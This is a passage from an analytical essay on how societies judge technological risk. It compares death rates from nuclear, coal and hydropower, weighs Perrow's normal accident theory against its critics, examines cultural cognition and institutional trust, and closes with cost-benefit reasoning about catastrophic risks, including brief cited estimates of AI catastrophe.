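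Dams are a harder case for anyone who treats public dread as a guide to danger. In August 1975 a typhoon brought extreme rain to Henan province in China, and the Banqiao dam and dozens of others collapsed. Estimates of the deaths range from 26,000 to 240,000, depending mainly on how many people are thought to have died of hunger and disease after the flood. Even the lowest estimate exceeds most projections of deaths from Chernobyl. Yet few people outside China have heard of Banqiao, and the public has never feared large dams nearly as much as reactors, partly because the Chinese government hid the scale of the disaster for years.

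Perrow classed dams as linear systems, but he knew they could do the harm he cared about most. In 1972 a mining company's dam at Buffalo Creek in West Virginia burst and destroyed a community. Perrow admired Kai Erikson's study of how the survivors tried to rebuild their lives. He also reported that an earthquake during the filling of the Koyna reservoir in India killed 177 people.

The Banqiao dam disaster is evidence against relying on dread as a warning, but weaker evidence against the considerations Perrow grouped under social rationality. The villagers had no control over the dam, never consented to it, and lost their lives and communities. Anyone who applied Perrow's questions about victims, control and consent to Chinese dams in 1974 would have been worried, but people's fears did not reflect those concerns.

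### What it costs to follow dread

If fear of reactors leads a country to burn more coal, the fear kills people. Electricity from coal causes deaths mainly through fine particles that people breathe every day. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007), in *Electricity generation and health*, estimated about 24.5 deaths from air pollution for each terawatt-hour of coal power in Europe. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, which a large reactor produces in about six weeks.) Their range was wide, from 6 to 98. Our World in Data's Hannah Ritchie (2020), in *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, combined such estimates with accident records, including Chernobyl and Fukushima:

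| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |

The nuclear death rate depends on which estimate of the Chernobyl deaths one accepts. It rises to about 0.18 deaths per terawatt-hour if we add Cardis's 16,000 to the 2,300 deaths around Fukushima and divide by the roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours that reactors have generated. That is six times higher, but still less than a hundredth of the rate for coal. To have been as deadly as coal, nuclear power would have had to kill nearly 2.5 million people by now, or about 600,000 using the bottom of Markandya and Wilkinson's range for coal.

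These are averages, and the effect of closing a particular reactor depends on what replaces it. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied what happened after Germany shut about half its nuclear capacity in response to Fukushima. They trained a statistical model on hourly data from German power plants to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated that the extra emissions caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, and that the phase-out's total cost was about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from those deaths.

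The figure of 1,100 deaths comes from models of power plants and of how pollution spreads, combined with studies of how pollution affects mortality, rather than from direct observation. The dollar figure also depends on the value assigned to a life. In the version they published in 2022, the economists estimated a lower cost, between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, but still concluded that the phase-out was worth it only to someone who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident.

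A rough calculation supports them. Suppose an accident at one of the eight closed reactors could have killed 100,000 people. To average 1,100 deaths a year, such an accident would have to happen about once every 91 years across the eight reactors, or once every 730 reactor-years. The world has accumulated about twenty times that many reactor-years without an accident of that size.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found another way that fear led to deaths in Japan. After Fukushima, Japan stopped all its reactors and imported fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. Because regions had relied on nuclear power to different degrees, the economists could compare places with larger and smaller price increases. Where the price rose, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather.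 The economists estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28% of the population.

Neidell and colleagues concluded that stopping the reactors killed more people than the accident. The 1,280 deaths are fewer than the 2,300 that officials attribute to the evacuation, so the conclusion depends on deaths in the rest of the country. If the effect was similar everywhere, the national total would be about 4,600. The estimate also relies on separating the effect of prices from everything else that changed after the earthquake, including campaigns to save energy. And the government could have kept the reactors closed while helping people with their heating bills. Still, the study leaves out deaths from the additional air pollution, so the full toll of the shutdown may well have been higher.

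### Rare accidents, lost land and other sources of power

Defenders of Perrow can reply that the record is too short to contain the worst accident, and that nuclear power may yet have one comparable to the Banqiao dam failure of August 1975. Almost all of hydropower's 1.3 deaths per terawatt-hour come from Banqiao. Without it, the figure would be about 0.04, close to nuclear power's, and an analyst in July 1975 would have thought dams about thirty times safer than they turned out to be.

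Perrow cited the sociologist John Downer for the view that experience with reactors is too small to be statistically meaningful. He also recommended what Lee Clarke, another sociologist, calls "possibilistic" thinking, which considers what could happen as well as what probably will. This would have helped at Fukushima, whose former director said that there was no precedent for a tsunami and that the thought had never crossed his mind. But Downer's claim is too strong. Three accidents in 14,500 reactor-years are consistent with a wide range of accident rates but rule out many others, though they are much weaker evidence of how many people the worst accident would kill. Possibilistic thinking is also a poor way to rank technologies, because terrible things are possible with nearly all of them. A company could use it to decide to move its generators upstairs, but not to decide whether to replace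 a reactor with a coal plant or a dam.

The death rates also leave out land and communities, which were central to Perrow's objection. The Fukushima accident emptied whole towns, and many people never went back. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of compensation, clean-up and dismantling at 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion. At $12 billion a year, Germany's phase-out would pay for itself if it prevented one such accident every 16 years, or about every 55 years at the low end of the revised estimate of the phase-out's cost. Eight reactors would have to be far more dangerous than the world average to have accidents that often, although the $190 billion doesn't measure the experience of losing a town.

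The best reply is that coal was not the only alternative to nuclear power. Germany was building wind and solar power quickly, and it could have closed its coal plants before its reactors. That would have been a much better policy, but it is an argument about the order of closures. As long as any coal plant is running, a reactor that stays open can replace some of its output. If a country closes its last coal plants first, closing its reactors out of fear does much less harm.

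Perrow also could less easily have made this reply in 1984. He recommended solar power, which was then very expensive, and "safe coal-fired plants", and wrote that neither had catastrophic potential. That was true only because his definition left out routine pollution, and this omission is probably the most serious mistake in the chart.

### Can good organizations prevent system accidents?

Perrow advised abandoning nuclear power because he thought serious accidents were inevitable. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley began to study organizations that seemed to prove him wrong. Their work became known as high reliability theory. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, describes aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck full of fuel and explosives. The crews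 are young and many leave every year, yet serious accidents are uncommon for such dangerous work.

The Berkeley group attributed this to how the crews work. Crew members agree that safety matters, train constantly, study small mistakes and back each other up. They also avoid Perrow's dilemma of centralization and decentralization by following the chain of command in quiet periods and passing authority to whoever knows most about the problem when the deck gets busy. Even a junior sailor can then stop a landing.

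The safety engineer Nancy Leveson thought the group had chosen easy cases. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it, as Perrow had observed. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes, and flying them safely is its main purpose. The Berkeley researchers themselves wrote that these organizations had nearly full knowledge of their technology. The space shuttle is a much harder case. More than 3,000 of its roughly 4,000 most critical components had waivers that allowed it to fly with problems engineers had not fully resolved. Its managers could hardly put safety first, because the safest choice was always not to launch.

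So the carriers and control towers may not contradict Perrow, but they do show that organization matters a great deal. Perrow noted in 1999 that the accident rate for air travel in Africa was 26 times the American rate. Since airlines everywhere fly much the same kinds of aircraft, complexity and coupling in the machine can't explain a difference that large.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tried to test the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear arsenal, which should have favoured high reliability theory because its commanders had strict discipline, plenty of money and every reason to avoid an accidental war. He searched the records for near misses and found a worrying number.

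One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as the signal for war, and pilots headed for the runway in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It was there to make the warning system more reliable by watching over the base's early-warning radar. If it had hit the radar and a bomb had gone off, commanders might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked.

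Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow better, partly because military organizations had hidden or explained away mistakes instead of learning from them. Perrow welcomed the book and said that Sagan had recognized more clearly than he had how group interests inside organizations can defeat a commitment to safety. But there was no accidental war, so one can also read Sagan's cases as successful recoveries. La Porte and Rochlin complained in 1994 that their critics had misunderstood them. They said they wanted to know how some organizations perform so well, and had never claimed that good organization could rule out accidents. On that account, the disagreement is one of degree. Sagan's near misses show that good organization fails more often than outsiders realize, which matters most when a single failure could start a war.

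A safe record can also hide growing danger. In 1994 American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, after three years of safe daily flights. Scott Snook, who taught at West Point, found that pilots, controllers and helicopter crews had each adapted the rules in small, sensible ways, until they were no longer following the same ones. He found no serious failure behind the shootdown, and called this gradual change "practical drift".

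### Whether anyone can test the theory

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins made a more basic complaint in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), that Perrow had given no way to measure complexity or coupling. Without a measure, safe systems are no better a test of the theory than accidents are, because a defender can decide that a safe system that looked dangerous must have been loosely coupled all along. Leveson's reply about air traffic control comes close to doing this. Hopkins also thought the theory covered very few accidents, because most follow warnings that managers ignored. He later argued that managers had ignored warnings before Three Mile Island too.

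Frederick Wolf, a chemical engineer, found a way to measure complexity for one industry. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), he compared American refineries and found that the more complex ones had more accidental releases of hazardous substances, as Perrow would predict. But one of Wolf's collaborators observed that the largest and most complex refineries in the sample were also the oldest, at about 70 years, because their owners had kept adding to them for longer than anyone working there could remember. Since aging equipment could also explain the releases, the study is good evidence that complex refineries are dangerous but weaker evidence that complexity is the reason.

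Leveson agreed with Perrow about what makes systems dangerous but thought he gave up too easily on making them safer. Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow was right that backups add complexity but wrong to treat them as the only way to improve safety. Engineers can also use a less hazardous material, remove unnecessary connections or shape two plugs so that nobody can swap them. They can limit the harm from accidents they haven't foreseen, too. Lifeboats, for example, can save passengers even if nobody predicted what would sink the ship.

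Her own method treats safety as a problem of control. According to *System safety* (2018), it shifts attention from preventing failures to enforcing constraints on how the system behaves. She often uses the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its software probably mistook vibrations from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut off the engines high above the ground. The legs and the software both worked as their designers intended. An engineer looking for parts that might break would miss this problem, but one who starts from the rule that the engines must not stop before landing might find it.

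This seems right about design, and it makes Perrow's claim of inevitability hard to defend as a general rule. It doesn't settle whether to build a particular reactor. Dulac and colleagues accept that simpler, less tightly coupled designs can perform worse, and that engineers can't decide how much risk is acceptable in exchange for better performance.

### Accidents that expose a wrong theory

John Downer found a different reason to think some accidents are inevitable, one that doesn't depend on complexity or tight coupling. In "737-Cabriolet" (2011), he examined a 1988 Aloha Airlines flight that lost a large section of its roof at 24,000 feet. One flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Engineers had known the fuselage would develop cracks, but they believed the structure would stop a crack from spreading and release the pressure through a small flap. They had tested this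 by driving blades into a pressurized fuselage. But the aircraft had many tiny cracks close together, which joined up.

Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because engineers relied on a belief that was reasonable at the time but turned out to be false. Every test rests on assumptions about what matters, and nobody can check them all. Engineers can learn something general from epistemic accidents, whereas Perrow's system accidents come from chance combinations of failures that may never recur. An epistemic accident can also happen again until engineers learn its lesson, because every aircraft of the same design contains the same error.

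In his later book *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argues that airliners became extremely reliable because manufacturers changed their designs slowly and investigators learned from decades of crashes. The nuclear industry has not had enough accidents to learn in the same way. The formal calculations look similar in both industries, but only aviation has had enough experience to correct them.

Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima should at least have made people more doubtful of the calculations. In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), Downer asked why this hardly happened, and found four common ways of explaining the disaster away. Some commentators said that the plant had not really failed, because the tsunami was larger than the plant was designed to withstand. Others said that Fukushima had no bearing on reactors with better designs or regulators, that the disaster happened because people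 broke the rules, or that engineers had now fixed the problem. The American Nuclear Society used the first and last of these arguments the day after the earthquake, in a passage that Perrow quoted. It suggested that containing the radioactive material "could actually be considered a 'success'" and promised that the industry would learn and redesign.

Each explanation may be partly true, since Onagawa did survive and Chernobyl's design was unusually bad. But a probability of failure should account for large waves, weak regulators and people who break rules. If experts find a reason to exclude every accident, no accident can show that the estimate was wrong. Downer's argument gives the public a good reason to distrust very small calculated probabilities, but it doesn't provide an alternative estimate. A government that rejects the experts' figure for reactors still has to compare reactors with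 coal plants, whose harm is much better known.

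## Are public fears mistakes, values or politics? The dispute from 1982 on

A government that compares reactors with coal plants also has to decide how to respond to voters who fear the reactors far more. If their fear rests on a factual mistake, officials can try to correct the mistake and otherwise leave the fear out of the decision. If it expresses their values, a democracy has reason to act on it even when experts disagree. Fear may also come from loyalty to a political group, or from experience with companies and regulators that failed to do their jobs. Scholars have often argued for one of these explanations against the others, although one person's fear can have all four causes.

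### Mistakes

Stephen Breyer, an American judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, blamed public alarm for much wasteful regulation. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) he described a case that had come before him over a toxic waste site in New Hampshire. One company was still contesting the last part of the clean-up, which would cost $9.3 million. No children played at the site, because it was a swamp. It was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year without significant harm, and the extra work would have raised this to 245 days.

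Breyer thought that public alarm, Congress and the regulatory agencies reinforced one another. In his account, vivid stories frighten voters, Congress passes rigid laws, and agencies facing uncertain science make cautious assumptions, which produce more frightening risk estimates. Environmental Protection Agency staff had already found part of this pattern in *Unfinished Business* (1987), which ranked environmental problems by risk and showed that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to that ranking. Hazardous waste got a lot of attention, while indoor radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, got little. Breyer proposed a small, elite group of civil servants who would compare risks across the whole government, at some distance from politics, and move money to where it would save the most lives.

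The swamp is hard to defend, but experts' comparisons can mislead too. Breyer had reprinted a table in which some regulations appeared to cost billions of dollars per life saved. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown, examined the figures in *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998). She found that the government had never adopted some of the most expensive rules, and that the economist behind the table had discounted future deaths at 10% a year. At that rate, preventing a death 30 years from now counts as preventing about 0.06 of a death today, so a rule that prevents it looks about 17 times as expensive per life saved. Rules against carcinogens look especially expensive, because cancer can take decades to appear. How much to discount a future life is a value judgement, and under Breyer's proposal civil servants would have made that judgement out of public view.

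Cass Sunstein added more psychology to the case against public fear, especially in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He relied partly on the availability heuristic, and also argued that strong emotion produces "probability neglect", in which people think about how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is.

Rottenstreich and Hsee demonstrated this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a penalty, and to name the most they would pay to avoid it. Each person answered one version. These were the median answers:

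| Penalty | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A short, painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

For the money, the answers roughly followed the expected loss, which is 20 cents at 1% and $19.80 at 99%. For the shock, raising the chance from 1% to 99% raised the price by less than half. The unpleasantness of waiting for a possible shock is unlikely to explain this, because it would mean that people paid $7 to avoid the worry and only $3 more to avoid near-certain pain. A voter who thinks about reactors in this way might demand almost as much protection against a 1 in a million chance of disaster as against a 1 in 10,000 chance.

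Sunstein held that "democratic governments should respond to people's values, not to their blunders", and his remedy was cost-benefit analysis. It requires officials to consider how likely a feared harm is, as well as harms that a frightened public overlooks, such as smoke from the coal plant that replaces a reactor. From 2009 to 2012 he ran the White House office that reviews American regulations, partly by comparing their costs and benefits.

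But analysts learn people's values partly from surveys of what they would pay to avoid a risk, and the same blunders affect the answers. Paying $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock implies that the shock is as bad as losing $700, while paying $10 to avoid a 99% chance implies that it is about as bad as losing $10. Analysts also tend to discard "protest" answers from people who refuse to name a price or name an absurd one. Some of these people may be confused, but others object to buying and selling safety, and discarding their answers leaves that value out of the analysis.

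### Values

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, argued that value judgements enter earlier, when experts estimate the risk. Suppose a chemical gives cancer to 10% of laboratory animals, and people drink water that exposes them to a thousandth of that dose. If the harm is proportional to the dose, one person in 10,000 will get cancer, or 1,000 people in a population of 10 million. If the body can neutralize small doses, nobody will. The animal data fit both assumptions, so the analyst has to choose between them. A sensible choice depends partly on whether it would be worse to overlook 1,000 cancers or to ban a harmless chemical.

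She still thought some estimates were better than others. Analysts can check predictions against experience, and she wanted governments to give more weight to experts whose earlier predictions had been accurate. Rasmussen's *Reactor Safety Study* did badly on this test. Freudenburg and Pastor's *Public Responses to Technological Risks* (1992) quotes her as saying that all the values from operating experience fell outside the study's 90% confidence bands. If the bands had been about right, roughly nine in ten values should have fallen inside them.

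When the evidence can't settle whether a technology is dangerous, a regulator risks either allowing a dangerous one or banning a safe one. Scientists usually demand strong evidence before accepting a claim, to avoid false alarms. That rule is reasonable for deciding what to publish, but it has odd results in regulation. An official who bans chemicals only when 95% sure that they are dangerous is acting as if banning a safe one were 19 times as bad as allowing a dangerous one (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19).

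Shrader-Frechette thought those who impose a risk should bear the burden of proof. A company gets most of the profit from its technology and usually knows most about the hazard, while its neighbours have seldom agreed to the danger and may struggle to win compensation. She therefore argued that, under real uncertainty, protecting the public from harm should come before protecting the company from a mistaken ban.

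This argument is persuasive when a company wants to bury chemical waste beside a town, because the company could usually pay to put the waste somewhere safer. It is much less helpful with reactors, because blocking one may expose other people to coal smoke, and it isn't clear which technology should bear the burden of proof. In practice, coal would probably win by default because it is older, however many people it was killing.

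### Politics and culture

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had already offered a different explanation of why people pick out some dangers and ignore others. In one of their examples, retold in the New York Review of Books, a people in Zaire suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for concern. Douglas and Wildavsky thought that Americans were just as selective, and that a group chooses to worry about dangers that help it stay together.

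Douglas and Wildavsky applied this to the environmental movement. They argued that a company or government agency can keep its people with salaries and promotions, but a voluntary group of equals has little with which to keep its members. Such a group is more likely to survive if its members believe that the outside world is corrupt and poses a terrible threat. Belief in irreversible pollution by big industry serves this purpose well. Douglas and Wildavsky called these groups sects and compared them with religious communities that survive by keeping themselves pure.

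The reviewer enjoyed the theory but objected that "some pollution is real". The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, believe that a person who eats vegetables and then drinks milk will harm the cows. This belief helps keep them apart from neighbouring farmers, but it is false. Industrial pollutants, however, do make people ill. The reviewer also mentioned a liquefied gas terminal on the Thames. A British government report had estimated the annual chance of an accident there killing more than 1,500 people at one in a thousand. That risk is enough to explain why people would fear the terminal, without a theory of sects.

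The description of protesters was also doubtful. Freudenburg and Pastor point out that case studies of local campaigns mostly found angry but rational people who had led fairly conservative private lives, many of them homeowners worried about their families' health. Douglas and Wildavsky's theory may help explain why a national organization campaigns against one real danger and not another, but it can't show that the danger is small.

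Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, made the theory testable. He and his colleagues used questionnaires to place people on two scales, one running from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to a preference for collective solutions. They used the term "cultural cognition" for people's tendency to believe whatever facts suit their group's values. Hierarchical individualists, for instance, tend to admire industry and dislike regulation, so they are inclined to think industry is safe.

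In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan and three colleagues gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented experiment. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. So 25% of the users got worse, compared with 16% of the others, but many people see the 223 and conclude that the cream works. More than half the participants who saw this version got the answer wrong. Those who were good with numbers were more likely to get it right, whatever their politics.

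Other participants saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, and where crime had fallen or risen. The researchers swapped the labels for some people, so the correct answer was sometimes that the ban worked and sometimes that it failed. Highly numerate people were about 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their political side than when it didn't. Among less numerate people, the gap was about 25 points.

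This is a problem for anyone who thinks people would agree with the experts if they thought harder. Skilled participants probably accepted their first impression if they liked it, and checked the percentages if they didn't. (Later replications have generally found the political bias, but it is less certain that numerate people are more prone to it.) Kahan had seen a similar pattern for nuclear power in a 2012 survey of 1,540 Americans. The two cultural groups that disagreed most about it were further apart among people who scored well on science and mathematics.

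Many risks don't divide people in this way. In the United States, opinions about artificial sweeteners, mobile-phone radiation and genetically modified food have little to do with worldview, and people who know more science tend to agree with the experts. According to the Pew Research Center (2015), 88% of American scientists thought genetically modified food was safe, but only 37% of adults did. Breyer and Sunstein's explanation works fairly well for these risks and worst for those that people argue about in elections.

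### The 2006 exchange

Kahan thought his findings undermined Sunstein's case for leaving risk to experts. In a 2005 blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, he described Sunstein's ordinary citizen as an "irrational weigher", someone who tries to compare costs and benefits but does it badly. *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of *Laws of Fear* by Kahan, Paul Slovic and colleagues, argued that people instead judge a risk by what accepting it would mean for their idea of a good society. An expert who dismisses their fear as a mistake is therefore overruling a value. Perrow had taken the dread factor from Slovic's surveys.

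The same review contains a backhanded defence of Sunstein. If disputes about guns or reactors are contests over whose way of life the law endorses, cost-benefit analysis could reduce conflict by hiding this behind numbers. That would be a real benefit, but it is strange for a democracy to rely on a method that would work only while people failed to notice its purpose.

Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality, not an alternative to it. People know little about most dangers, so they adopt the beliefs of those around them, and they let their moral commitments affect their judgement of the facts. He saw both habits as further sources of factual error. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, still held that officials committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss such beliefs. But they admitted mixed feelings about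 which beliefs deserve respect, and said they had overstated their position if they seemed to want the law to follow every culturally grounded fear, however misguided.

Sunstein seems to me to be right on the main point. Suppose egalitarians want the government to ban a harmless chemical because they think it is poisoning a river. Their belief may well have come from their values, but a ban would not protect anyone. If they would still want the ban after learning that the chemical was harmless, the danger was not their real reason, and they should have to defend the real one in public. Likewise, if the chemical were killing people and individualists accepted this but still opposed a ban, calling their view a cultural value would hardly excuse it.

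Kahan and his colleagues were right about the narrower point that people rarely judge how great a danger is separately from how much it matters. An analyst therefore can't identify people's values just by removing their mistaken beliefs.

### What cultural cognition does to Perrow's argument

Cultural cognition weakens Perrow's claim that public fear contains information about danger. If fears follow group identity, people would have many of the same fears whether or not reactors were dangerous.

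Suppose 80% of egalitarians would fear reactors if reactors were dangerous, and 70% would fear them even if they were safe, because they distrust big industry. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that reactors are dangerous and then learns that one egalitarian fears them should raise that figure only to about 11%. Hearing from a thousand more would add much less than their number suggests, because most of them would have got the fear from the same source.

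The same caution applies to the opinions of people who are not afraid. Hierarchical individualists have their own reasons to think well of the nuclear industry, and Kahan and Slovic thought that worldviews influence experts' assessments too. The finding therefore makes lay opinion on both sides weaker evidence about the danger of reactors, and expert opinion weaker to some extent, but it does not show how dangerous reactors are.

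A change in opinion can be better evidence of why people fear a technology than the opinion itself. Towns with nuclear plants had long been more favourable to them than the rest of the country, but Freudenburg and Pastor report that this difference seems to have ended after Three Mile Island. The residents changed their minds because they had learned something about reactors, not because they had all adopted egalitarian values. Perrow argues that the public drew a reasonable inference from the accident, and his argument doesn't depend on who drew it.

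Two of Perrow's claims hold up better. He argued that public fear expresses values and that people exposed to a technology have a right to decide about it. But he wrote about the public's values as if they were mostly shared. If Kahan is right, many fights over technology are between citizens with opposed values, and a government that defers to one group's social rationality will overrule another's.

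### Trust

Hardly anyone can inspect a reactor, so people's opinions of it depend partly on whether they trust those in charge. The sociologist William Freudenburg thought this explained why public concern had grown while life became safer. In *Risk, responsibility and recreancy* (2001), he wrote that both changes may come from specialization. Specialists have greatly reduced the risk of death, but everyone now depends on more strangers to do their jobs properly. He used the old word "recreancy" for institutions' failure to carry out their duties with the vigour that public trust requires.

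Freudenburg (1993), in *Risk and Recreancy*, found that trust in the responsible institutions strongly predicted local attitudes to a proposed site for low-level nuclear waste. Support for the site differed by 7 to 15 percentage points with characteristics such as age and education, by 10 to 25 points with values or ideology, and by 40 to 60 points or more with trust. Opposition may also cause some of the distrust, because a person who already hates the project has a reason to say that its managers are untrustworthy. Still, the gap between trust and values is large, which suggests that worldview is only part of the explanation.

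Distrust can also be well founded. Freudenburg and Pastor cite a review of toxic waste disputes that included 19 in which residents discovered the problem before officials did. In 18 of these, the residents considered the official response inadequate. They were hardly impartial judges of that response, but they had been right that there was a problem.

The pair also described a cycle nearly the reverse of Breyer's. While the public trusts an agency, few people watch it closely, and industry lobbying and tight budgets make it lax. This makes accidents more likely, and an accident brings criticism. The agency can respond by tightening its rules or, more easily, by calling its critics emotional and ill-informed. Freudenburg and Pastor accepted that some critics are ill-informed, but objected that researchers had spent years testing whether the public was irrational and had seldom tested whether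 the agencies were doing their work. Both cycles probably exist. Breyer's can occur when a hazard has the public's attention, as in his swamp example, and Freudenburg and Pastor's when it doesn't, as with the ignored warnings before Three Mile Island.

Kathleen Tierney, a sociologist who studies disasters, took this further in *Toward a Critical Sociology of Risk* (1999). She wanted her colleagues to focus less on how people perceive risks and more on how companies and governments create them and decide who will bear them. This turns Perrow's defence of social rationality into a criticism of elites, since questions about fairness and power also apply to whoever pays for a risk analysis. Before the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, for example, officials had approved a plan for dealing with spills in Alaska, but Lee Clarke found that its value was almost entirely symbolic. Supporters and opponents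 of a technology both have interests, which are a good reason to check their calculations but don't show that the calculations are wrong.

### Who frames the problem

Experts and the public may also be answering different questions. Many people want to know who needs a new technology, who will control it and who will take responsibility if it goes wrong. MacGillivray and Pidgeon, in *Risk and rationality*, describe how regulators tend to reduce such disputes to narrow technical problems about risk. Regulators then often consult the public after the technical analysis, when there is little left to influence. A resident who says "it isn't safe" at that stage may be using the only objection the regulator will accept.

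MacGillivray and Pidgeon also criticize the "deficit model", the assumption that people disagree with experts because they lack knowledge or reason badly. They associate Breyer and Sunstein with a school that has helped to sustain this assumption, and report the complaint that the school relies on an oversimplified reading of laboratory research. For example, people do poorly on some abstract logic puzzles, but much better when the same puzzle is about catching someone who breaks a social agreement. MacGillivray and Pidgeon accept that experiments have become more realistic, which weakens the complaint. They note that people who couldn't run a trial of a genetically modified crop can still question its design and assumptions. That is true and a good reason to consult them early, but somebody still has to establish whether the crop is safe.

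By 2026 some engineers were making a similar case to their own profession. At a conference on probabilistic safety assessment, Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026), in *Beyond the Triplet*, argued that risk analysis is political. They did not mean that hazards are imaginary, since a brittle component can break whether or not anyone has listed it. They meant that somebody has to decide which harms to count, whose harms they are and how much loss is tolerable. The "triplet" is Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios, probabilities and consequences. Troxell and colleagues would keep it and add four things:

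- who bears the harm and who gets the benefit
- whether the harm comes at once, builds up slowly or appears much later
- whether the people exposed agreed to it, have any control over it and have a say in the decision
- whether there may be kinds of harm that nobody can yet list, which they consider a particular problem with artificial intelligence

Perrow's book already made most of these points. The engineers are more careful than he was about fear. They think it can be distorted and still point to something the analysis has missed. But they say no more than he did about how to weigh the considerations they add.

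To weigh these things democratically, a government would need to know what people would want if they accepted the relevant facts. Opinion polls can't show this when many respondents are mistaken, and cost-benefit analysts have to infer it from wages and surveys. Kahan's research gives some hope of finding out more directly. In a 2015 experiment, he and his colleagues had some people read about geoengineering, the use of technology to counteract climate change, before assessing a study that warned existing limits on emissions were too weak. Hierarchical individualists who had read about geoengineering were more willing to accept the study without giving up their values, apparently because accepting the problem no longer seemed like an attack on industry.

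## Cost-benefit analysis of extreme outcomes, from 2004 to the debate over AI

Economists mostly defended reactors, while Perrow attacked their methods. But cost-benefit analysis can also favour rejecting a technology, because even a small chance of an accident can outweigh very large benefits if the accident could kill enough people.

Suppose a disaster would kill everyone in the United States, about 330 million people, and a programme would reduce its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The programme would save 330,000 lives on average. At $10 million per life, the usual value of a statistical life, it would be worth $3.3 trillion, or about 12% of annual US GDP. By economists' own standard, the government should be willing to spend $100 billion on it.

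The $3.3 trillion figure is rough. It amounts to $10,000 per person, which many households could not pay, and nobody has observed what people would pay to prevent the deaths of everyone they know. But even a tenth of the total, $330 billion, would fund a great deal of prevention.

Richard Posner, a federal judge who helped found the economic analysis of law, argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that governments were neglecting catastrophic risks. One example was a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists had discussed a remote possibility that its collisions would create "strangelets", a form of matter that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, or about $100,000 for each of the 6 billion people then alive, a hundredth of the value usually placed on a life. Even at that low value, a 1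 in 10 million chance of disaster per year would mean an expected loss of $60 million a year, enough to make it doubtful that a physics experiment with no obvious practical use was worth the risk.

The 1 in 10 million was hypothetical, and physicists' attempts to put an upper limit on the real risk did not inspire confidence. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risks, the laboratory asked four physicists to review the danger. Under one set of assumptions, they put the chance of extinction below 1 in 5,000. They considered this a comfortable margin and were ready to reassure the public with it, but with 6 billion people alive, a 1 in 5,000 chance of extinction is an expected loss of 1.2 million lives. After the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent criticized their reasoning, they lowered the limit to 1 in 50,000 and said they were not trying to decide what risk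 was acceptable. Both figures were upper limits under very cautious assumptions, so the real risk may have been zero.

Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, accepted that a cost-benefit analysis might show some very strict safety limits to be too strict, because the physics experiments had scientific value. He objected to treating every risk analysis as a way to justify an experiment physicists had already decided to run.

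In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter that first circulated in 2023, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley applied Posner's kind of argument to a wider set of dangers. They counted only disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. For the next 100 years, they used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for artificial intelligence, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17% in a century, or 1.85% in a decade. Since at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people would die, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

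No accident record can confirm these estimates. The figure for AI is the product of two judgements, a 50% chance of human-level AI within the century and a 20% chance that it would then end in catastrophe. But the argument doesn't depend on AI, because an American's risk over the decade is still about 0.45% without it.

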